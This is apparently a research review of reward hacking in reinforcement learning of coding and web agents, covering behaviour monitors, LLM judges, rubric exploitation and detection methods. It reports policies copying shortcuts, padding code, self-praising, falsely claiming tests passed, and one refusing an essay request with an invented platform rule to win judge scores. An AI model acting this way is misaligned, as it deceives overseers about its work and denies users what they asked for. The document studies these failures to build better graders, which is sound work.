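The team addresses this with its behaviour monitor, which has a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry specifies the evidence to look for, what the agent might have gained and how the training system should respond. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system applies a token-level penalty. In principle, this can discourage the shortcut without discouraging the rest of the rollout. Cursor used text hints to tackle the same problem.

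The list grows during training. At regular intervals, the team samples rollouts from the current policy, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent reads them for new strategies, and the team adds those that recur.

To measure the monitor's effect, the Qwen team trained its model Qwen-Turbo with and without it. In the table, a pass is "hacked" if the rollout triggered the monitor and "clean" if it didn't. The last column is the sum of the two. All figures are percentages of attempts, first without the monitor and then with it.

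| Benchmark | Hacked passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

Test results alone would have favored the model without the monitor by almost eight points. Shortcuts also seem to have helped more on the harder benchmark. In the run without the monitor, 67% of flagged rollouts on SWE-Bench Pro passed, compared with 48% of the others. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 80% and 75%. These gaps don't measure the exact benefit of shortcuts, because the agent may have taken them on different tasks from those it solved honestly, but it would make sense for copying to help most where honest work often failed.

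The monitor used in training also determines which passes count as clean. If the policy learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, passes obtained that way would be counted as clean. The fall in hacked passes from 28.57% to 0.56% could therefore mean that the policy gave up shortcuts or that it moved to some that the monitor misses. The reviewing agent makes the second explanation less likely, but it may miss some shortcuts too. Disconnecting the evaluation from the network, as the Qwen team did when evaluating longer projects, would give a more independent check, at least for solutions that the agent finds online.

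The 20-point rise in clean passes also doesn't mean that the model's skill rose by 20 points. Without the monitor, the model took a flagged shortcut in 51% of its attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and the clean score counted all of those attempts as failures. The model could probably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut. The monitor removed the reward for copying, so the model had to solve the tasks itself, and its clean score came closer to its actual ability.

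### Right about models, often wrong about pages

Web pages need a different grader because a page can run without errors and still look bad or have a button that does nothing. The Qwen team first built a *static judge*, a language model that reads the source code and looks at screenshots of the rendered page. A checklist breaks each request into about 26 items, and the judge scores each item from 0 to 10. About 38% of the items concern function, 19% concern content, and the rest cover visual quality, layout, user experience and technical matters. The checklists also helped human annotators agree, partly by making them less likely to favour a page that looked impressive but didn't work.

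The team compared the judge with human annotations on 671 tasks and eight models. A Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical. The other column gives the share of 15,698 individual comparisons in which the judge and the humans agreed.

| Judge | Prompt | Spearman correlation of model rankings | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
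| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

*The Verification Horizon* calls the last measure "battle agreement" but doesn't define it or explain how it treats ties. Ties probably count as a third outcome, on which the judge and the humans can also disagree. If every comparison had a winner, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and a judge at 34% would be wrong about most pairs and could hardly rank the models well.

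*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did count ties, so it can be used to estimate how often a judge would agree with experts by chance. Its experts compared 654 pairs of web pages and called 17% of them ties. A judge that never called a tie and picked winners at random would agree with them 42% of the time. Language models that scored one page at a time agreed with the experts 45% to 64% of the time, the best judge that compared two pages directly did so 70% of the time, and humans about 85%. By this estimate, Qwen's static judge does no better than chance on individual pairs, unless Qwen's annotators recorded far more ties than the *WebDevJudge* experts did.

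Such a judge can rank models well because its errors on individual pages largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of them. In an invented example, model A's page deserves two points more than model B's on every task, on a scale of 100, and the judge's score for each page has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. On a single task, the judge scores A's page higher 53% of the time. Averaged over 671 tasks, its scores rank A above B with a probability of 97%.

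Reinforcement learning compares a few attempts at the same task instead of using that kind of average. Because these attempts come from the same policy, they may be harder to distinguish than pages by different models. Even if the judge favors better pages only slightly, the effect can add up over many updates, and so can the effects of its biases.

The two measures even rank the judges differently. Qwen3.6-Max has the higher rank correlation, but with the default prompt it agreed with the humans on 971 fewer comparisons than Qwen3.7-Plus. With only eight models, the difference in correlation is weak evidence. The paper also reports Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings order differently. Its values of 0.786 for Qwen3.6-Max and 0.714 for Qwen3.7-Plus correspond to three and four misordered pairs out of 28, a difference of one pair. The thousands of individual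 comparisons are much more informative for choosing a training reward.

### Longer code for judges that can't click

The Qwen team then trained a policy with three judges in separate runs. The visual judge scores screenshots, the hybrid judge scores screenshots together with the source code, and the interactive judge also sees what happens when someone uses the page. With the two static judges, the policy raised its scores by writing more and more CSS (which controls a page's appearance) and JavaScript (which controls its behaviour). With the interactive judge, output length stayed stable and the policy scored higher on tests.

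The static judge's prompt, which states that dynamic behaviour "can only be verified via code", suggests how the extra code earned points. Suppose a checklist item requires a form that rejects invalid email addresses. The judge sees a picture of an empty form and a validation function in the source, but it can't observe whether the function ever runs. If the policy adds another handler and styles for error messages, the judge has more apparent evidence that the page meets the requirement, and a fault in that code lowers the score only if the judge spots it by reading. The prompts warn the judge against being misled this way, and the strict version states that an element's existence doesn't prove that it works, but even a judge that reads more critically can't test the form by using it. A judge that relied on screenshots alone would have less reason to reward hidden JavaScript, though extra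 CSS could still make the page look richer.

Li and colleagues measured this weakness by giving judges 502 small checks of whether a web page supported a particular action. GPT-4.1, which read the code, recognised 90.0% of the features that worked, but only 72.1% of the features it judged to be working really were. An agent that operated the page recognised only 70.3% of the working features, because it sometimes got lost or misread the page, but 82.4% of those it judged to be working really were. Both judges had an overall accuracy of 75.1%.

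The judge and the agent can be equally accurate without being equally good for training. A policy can learn to write code that looks as if it works, and a judge that accepts such code will reward it every time. When the agent fails to find a working button, a good page loses points, but the policy can't gain much from this error. At most it might learn to build pages that are easy for the agent to operate, with large buttons and few menus.

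### How the interactive judge works

The interactive judge, which like Cognition's browser agent tries the finished page, works in three stages:

1. A planning model receives the checklist and information about the page, including its visible controls and the keys it responds to. It writes the complete list of actions in one go. For the email form, it might plan to type an address without an @ sign, press the submit button and wait for an error message.
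2. An automated browser carries out the list and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording against the checklist, with the source code alongside.

The Qwen team chose this fixed plan over an agent that looks at the page after every step, because such an agent costs more and its errors can build up. However, the fixed plan can't adapt. If a cookie banner covers the submit button, the remaining actions may achieve nothing, and the judge may conclude that a working form is broken.

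*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges with different inputs on 6,858 pairs of web applications, using real users' votes as the reference and excluding ties. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time when it read only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also saw a recording by an agent that looked at the page after every step. Across the experiments, this kind of agent consistently produced the most useful recordings, ahead of a plan written in advance and random clicking. With GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, however, interaction made no significant difference.

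These results weaken one of the Qwen team's two reasons for planning in advance, which is that errors accumulate. This was a problem for the older agent in *WebDevJudge*, which agreed with experts less often than the best judge that saw only code and a screenshot, but newer agents seem to handle the steps better. Cost is still a good reason, and Chi and colleagues themselves resorted to random clicking when they used interaction as a training reward.

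Interaction seems to help judges most with finding faults. In a separate set of AI-built games, GPT 5.6 Sol correctly identified 71.1% of the broken requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. For working requirements, the figures were nearly equal, at 92.1% and 91.0%.

### Whether observed behaviour is what keeps pages short

The Qwen team attributes the stable length to the interactive judge's reward coming from runtime behaviour and not from source code. That is not quite accurate, because the judge model also reads the source, so a policy could in principle still influence it with impressive-looking code. The recording presumably limits this, because a validation function earns little credit if the recording shows the form accepting an invalid address.

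Chi and colleagues tested the two kinds of evidence separately by training two reward models to predict which of two web pages people prefer. One saw only the code, and the other saw only recordings of random clicks. They then used each as the reward for training a model with 9 billion parameters. The policy trained with the recording-based reward wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained with the code-based reward, and 11.5% of its pages failed to build, compared with 18.7%. The two policies produced pages of comparable quality, so the additional code apparently added little that users would notice. An automated judge also preferred the recording-based policy's pages to the untrained model's by 6.7 percentage points, though this comparison includes only pages that built and rendered.

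This is good support for the Qwen team's explanation, from a different group using a different kind of reward, but it's unclear how much of the difference in length was padding. A reward model that never sees the source doesn't directly reward clear or complete code, so the policy trained with it might also leave out code that random clicks would never reach, such as handling for rare errors. Chi and colleagues excluded games from the training prompts because random clicks don't play them well, and any feature that takes a deliberate sequence of steps could have the same problem.

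The Qwen team also used the interactive judge to select training examples for an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus. The model attempted each task four times, and the team fine-tuned it on the attempts that the judge favoured. Its score on an internal benchmark with human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on QwenWebBench, another internal benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. The comparison doesn't include a version fine-tuned on attempts chosen by a static judge or at random, so some of the gain may come from the extra fine-tuning itself. QwenWebBench also appears to use the same interactive judge, which makes its result less independent than the human evaluation.

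An appendix measures how much the judge's scores vary from run to run. The team had the judge score the same recordings from QwenWebBench's 300 tasks five times and converted the results into Elo ratings, which express how often one model beats others. The standard deviation across runs was 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 for a version of Qwen3.7-Max, compared with a gap of about 40 points between the two models. The team concludes that the judge is stable enough to distinguish models and to serve as a training reward.

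Only the first half of that conclusion follows from the data. A rating summarises 300 tasks, but training uses each page's score separately. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the noise in one score is about 17 times the noise in an average over 300. The relevant measurement would be how often the judge changes its ranking of two attempts at the same task when it scores them again.

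### Grading whole projects

For larger tasks, such as writing an entire software library from a description, the Qwen team uses an agent as the grader. Such a project may need hundreds of tests, and each implementation has its own weak points that nobody could anticipate. The agent turns the description into a checklist, examines the code and gives an overall score. To evaluate the agent, the team had it score projects from a 104-task benchmark and compared its ranking of up to four attempts at each task with the ranking by the benchmark's own tests.

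The first versions of the agent sometimes read the code without running it, or tested individual functions but missed that the whole program didn't start. They also sometimes fixed a bug before grading the project, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for a failing test. Instructions against these habits raised the share of tasks on which the agent chose the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a still more detailed set of rules lowered it to 59.6%. The Qwen team concludes that overly prescriptive instructions can overwhelm the agent.

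With the best instructions and Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, Kendall's τ was 0.579. If there were no ties, the judge would have put about 79% of pairs in the right order. These were attempts at the same task, so the figure is better evidence of the judge's usefulness in reinforcement learning than the rank correlations for web pages are. However, the attempts came from several models, and the team chose them to differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than a policy's own attempts.

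The team used this agent to filter examples for fine-tuning, with modest results, and hasn't reported using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 filtered examples scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for one trained on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 examples without the filter took more computation but reached a best score of 24.75.

### Whether every fixed grader eventually fails

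The broadest claim in *The Verification Horizon* is that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the policy becomes more capable, so graders have to develop along with the models they train. The best evidence comes from the run without the behaviour monitor, where the share of attempts that passed the tests could keep rising while a growing part of those passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of clean passes dropped sharply. The tests stayed the same throughout, but as the policy changed, a pass became a less reliable sign that an attempt had avoided shortcuts.

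The code for the web pages followed a similar pattern, growing longer as training against the static judges continued. The team had also seen the problem in an earlier model. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new forms of reward hacking that emerged in later stages of reinforcement learning, after the developers had blocked the first ones, and they had to improve the block. Zhang's small model never learned to exploit its leaky tests, possibly because it wasn't capable enough, which is also consistent with the claim.

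These cases show that particular graders failed, but they don't show that every fixed grader must. The interactive judge stayed the same during its training run, and the paper reports no decline. The cases also don't separate two possible causes of failure. By the end of a run, the policy is more capable in general, but it has also adapted to one particular grader. If capability is the problem, a grader that worked for last year's model may fail on this year's from the first step. If adaptation is the problem, rotating between several graders or stopping early could help.

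The claim has shaped how the Qwen team uses feedback from real users. A language model labelled each user message in 125,528 recorded sessions between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the messages were negative about the assistant's previous work and only 3.5% were positive. Training then made the responses that users had approved more likely and those they had rejected less likely. The team chose this method over training a reward model to predict users' approval because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the gap between the prediction and what users want. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the sessions. An LLM judge still supplies the labels, but it reads what users wrote in past sessions, so the policy cannot adapt its work to the judge during training.

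For repository tasks, the team's remedy is to keep extending the monitor's list, but it hasn't shown that extending the list is what matters. It compared a monitor updated throughout training with no monitor at all. A third run, with the list frozen from the first day, would show whether the policy does learn to get around a fixed grader.

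## What happens when a model is trained against an LLM judge

Several groups have tested how a policy adapts to a fixed LLM judge. They train the policy on that judge's scores and measure the results with a stronger or independent judge. If only the training judge's scores rise, the policy is learning to satisfy that judge without doing better work, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Most of these experiments use medical questions, science questions or instruction following, where no test can settle whether an answer is good. The same is largely true of code style, which has no expected output to test against. But the judge in these experiments usually supplies the whole reward, while a coding agent's patch may also have to pass tests. A policy that fooled an essay judge by refusing every request would still fail those tests. The results therefore apply best to graders without a gate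 and to the layers that a coding grader adds on top of one.

### A weak judge and a panel of three

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

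On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, its scores stayed close to the panel's, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

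To measure the gap, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They then computed

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

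An inaccurate judge makes plenty of mistakes on honest answers, so the high starting values don't mean that the policy was already gaming the judge. The rise could also occur without more gaming, because once a policy has learned the criteria it can really meet, fewer new credits are deserved and ordinary errors make up a larger share of the total. The decline on HealthBench is stronger evidence that training with the weak judge did harm.

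The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The coding examples in this table are invented.

| The judge's error | Share of errors | What it might look like in code |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | The patch handles an empty file but not a missing one, and the criterion requires both |
| Infers something that the answer doesn't contain | 34.6% | The judge assumes that a function called "validate" checks its input |
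| Accepts something that is merely related | 29.4% | The patch adds a retry where the criterion requires a timeout |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same. A better judge therefore reduces the problem, but splitting compound criteria and naming exact requirements should help with either judge.

### Removing criteria at random

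A second experiment shows more precisely when the two judges' scores diverge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also scored its answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical prompts, both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then, every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

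Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. If every rubric contains a criterion such as "well-organized", the policy can learn one easy way to meet it and earn credit on every prompt. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at the same prompt get the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose that two patches differ on only one criterion, such as whether every function has an explanatory comment. If dropout removes each criterion with a 50% probability, the patches get equal rewards half of the time, and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. If one patch is better on four criteria, the rewards are equal only when all four are removed, which happens one time in sixteen. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so any remaining difference produces the same advantage regardless of its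 size. Dropout therefore halves the training on a shortcut that meets one criterion but barely affects training on broad improvements. Yang and colleagues make a related argument about the noise that dropout adds, but they present it as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in per cent.

| Policy and domain | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
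|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Removing 60% of the criteria made the 8B medical policy slightly worse than using the full rubric, probably because too few remained to cover what matters. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts, scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% for the unmodified rubric.

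Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. When two criteria describe the same requirement, removing each independently with 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which removes similar criteria together. It improved the stronger judge's score further in both domains and at every model size.

But dropout only slowed the decline. With the full rubric, the 8B policy's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, and with half the rubric removed it still fell 16.4 points. Dropout is most useful when developers don't know when to stop training, because stopping the full-rubric run near step 200, around its peak of 67.5%, would have produced a much better model than dropout did by step 600.

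Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheap signal for that. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers $o$, and compare how probable those answers are without and with the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\ell(o \mid \text{question}) - \ell(o \mid \text{question, rubric})\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy increasingly writes as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score did not signal this peak and was highest at or near the end. The method requires only the policy and the rubrics, so a coding company could try it with style rubrics. However, long sessions with tools may behave differently from single answers.

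### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness. Part of the explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted content. Longer answers met more of the criteria for required content but also contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't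 retrain with different weights to test the explanation.

The balance of a rubric may matter even more for code, since verbosity was one reason maintainers rejected patches in METR's study. A rubric that gives points for comments, error handling and extra tests would reward the kind of code that Cognition calls slop. Scale AI's repository rubrics are less prone to this problem because they also require small edits and no needless disruption.

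*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that looks for such gaps before training. One language model, the attacker, writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

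For instance, a rubric for a web form might require an error message when the email address is invalid. An attacker could submit a form that shows the message for every address, and the repaired rubric would also require the form to accept valid addresses. This automates the search for cheats in Cognition's hack report.

RubricArmor's repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine evaluation sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The improvement on the two coding sets was smaller, from 69.2% to 72.6% and from 69.0% to 71.7%. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics got the best result in 13 of 15 settings.

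That last result matters more, because how well a judge ranks finished answers is a poor guide to how well it works in training, as Shum and colleagues found with their two judges. Still, the attacker is a general language model, and the rubric stays fixed once training begins. A policy that makes thousands of attempts may find gaps that seven rounds of attack missed. *Rubric Armor* also doesn't check, as the hack report does, that a different but correct solution still passes.

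### Quality plus bias plus noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's consistent preferences, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Over many updates, much of the noise cancels out, while $B$ keeps favouring the same features. In this model, reward hacking is training that raises the average $B$ while average quality stays flat or falls.

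Nobody can observe $B$ separately in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues created a bias of known size. One judge scored answers normally. A second checked each answer for a single feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it detected that feature. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B and the policy was Qwen3-4B. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the bonus raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

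| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Friendly closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio measures the association between the feature and real success in the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Features with low ratios took longer to spread, perhaps because training for quality initially discouraged them. No hacking appeared in two further runs, one with friendly phrases in instruction following and the other with a fixed format in medicine.

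Once self-praise became established, its share rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps in both runs. It also lowered the policy's benchmark scores. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy ended at 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before any training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real judge's bias toward self-praise is probably weaker. However, the policy found the features in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Short trials could also miss the self-praise, since a run of 400 steps would have ended before either case of it began.

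In coding, a claim such as "all tests pass" could spread earlier than self-praise did here. An agent that has run its tests successfully has good reason to report it, so honest claims should be more common in successful rollouts. If the pattern in the table holds, a policy would easily learn a judge's preference for such claims. Nobody seems to have measured this odds ratio for coding agents.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the hidden scores. It compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has spread, and narrows down when it did. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. Simpler monitors, which read a few samples from each of 16 checkpoints separately, missed three of the six cases. Developers can use the agent's estimates to decide when to stop training,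 but they still have to fix the judge themselves.

### Code that declares itself correct

A model can raise its reward by praising its own code only if the judge gives credit for the praise, and LLM judges have given such credit. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took programs from a competition site, removed all the comments, and asked language models whether each program was correct. They then added the comment "correct code" at the top and asked again. The table gives the percentage of wrong Python programs that each judge accepted.

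| Judge | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 | 41.9 |

The judges also accepted more of the correct programs. Claude had been too strict, so when its acceptance rate for correct programs rose from 64.2% to 82.8%, its overall accuracy improved slightly. A benchmark that reports only accuracy could therefore miss this bias. It matters in reinforcement learning because the comment raises the expected reward of any program, right or wrong, and is very easy to write.

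When Moon and colleagues told Gemini to come up with test cases before scoring, the comment increased its acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. But the instruction also lowered Gemini's acceptance of correct programs that lacked the comment, from 79.7% to 63.8%. Adding eight functions that the program never calls also swayed Gemini, which then accepted more than half of the wrong programs. The Qwen team's static judges likewise rewarded longer code.

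These judges date from 2024, and newer ones make different mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises a test in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. This leaves comments less room to get bad code accepted, but more room to get good code past an over-strict judge. Persuasion can still work, however. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) varied one cue at a time in the judge's prompt, such as a claim about who wrote the code, and found that verdicts shifted considerably even though the code was the same.

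### Checks that were run and checks that were claimed

A grader that rewards visible self-verification can encourage agents to make a similar claim. Suppose that two agents fix the leap-year bug and both patches pass the hidden tests. The first agent ran the project's 42 tests after its last edit, and the second ran no tests. Both end with the message "I ran the full test suite and all 42 tests pass." A judge that reads only the patch and the message cannot distinguish them, so both get the 0.2 for self-verification in the formula from the first section. If the grader also subtracts 0.02 for each test run, as in the example about SWE-2, the first agent gets less reward than the second. Training would then favour claiming to have run the tests over running them, and a gate wouldn't prevent this because both patches work.

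Coding agents already make unfounded claims of this kind. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compares their final reports with records of what happened. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. In one case, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was validated and all citations resolved, one round after feedback had shown no matching citations. False claims can also sway judges that are given contrary evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the stated reasoning of web agents to describe invented progress, and the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and another judge wrongly accepted rose by 20 to 30 percentage points.

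An agent's opinion of its own patch cannot replace evidence that the patch works. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models' ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUC of 0.99 in the baseline condition, but 0.89 when a model rated a patch it had just written in the same turn. Models rated their own incorrect patches too highly, and reasoning before the rating did not correct this.

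A grader can avoid most of the problem by taking its evidence from the environment. The judge in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, receives the agent's report along with the record of tool calls, the test results the agent saw, and the results of hidden tests, so it can check a claim about testing against what the agent did. The record needs to include the commands as well as their output, because an agent could print "42 passed" without running any tests. An ordinary program could answer a simple question, such as whether a test command ran after the last edit, without being influenced by the agent's messages.

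Even a real command may not test whether the code works, as with the scripts by Qwen's building agent that only searched for a line of the official fix. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the same kind of shortcut and adds a judge that reads both a script's source and its execution trace. Reading both would also help when a policy writes its own tests.

### Judges that reason, and policies that fool them

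One response to careless judges is to have them reason before they score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies.

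Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the score from the gold standard rose at first and then fell. Larger judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this divergence between the two scores but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

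The judges' agreement with the gold standard before training had not predicted this. In the table, 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold standard's score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |
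| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low, with similar hacking |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less often than the 14B judge did, but the policy trained with the 4B judge scored far better. Longer reasoning by the judge also helped. A judge that used about 43 tokens per verdict allowed more hacking than one that used 200, and policies did best with a judge that used nearly 1,000.

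Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from the best policy, a trained Llama model, and found the same strategy in all of them. For example, when asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the model refused and cited a platform policy. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by an assessment that the refusal was correct and well explained. Finally, it invented a rule prohibiting exactly this kind of essay.

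The gold-standard judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers had changed its prompt several times to warn against the trick. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen policies did much worse there.

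A likely reason is that the small judges had learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so any trick that worked on them would tend to work on the gold standard too. Policies trained against judges that learned to reason without examples of the gold standard's reasoning did not score highly with the gold standard, which fits this explanation.

The result also limits what a second judge's scores can show. If they fall while the training score rises, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and Yang, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may be improving or may have found a trick that works on both judges. In this case, people had to read the outputs to find out which.

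A coding grader with a gate would give a refusal no reward, because a refusal fixes no bug. But the policy could still use parts of the strategy in a patch that works. For example, it might add a comment claiming that the project's conventions require a long function to stay in one piece, or that a reviewer has already approved the design. In a version of the experiment where judges compared two answers, the policy learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. A judge with access to the repository could check a supposed convention, but one that reads only the patch could not.

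Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy. A judge that reads only a coding agent's patch might need a smaller share of the compute, because the agent's rollouts already take a long time to run.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer with limited time would like to know which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple estimate. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

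$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. In an invented coding example, a judge accepts 60% of bad patches that carry a "correct code" comment, but the policy writes this comment in only 0.1% of patches. The judge accepts just 10% of bad patches that come with a false claim of passing tests, but the policy makes such claims in 4% of rollouts. The exposures are 0.0006 and 0.004, so the false claim is the more urgent problem even though the judge usually rejects it.

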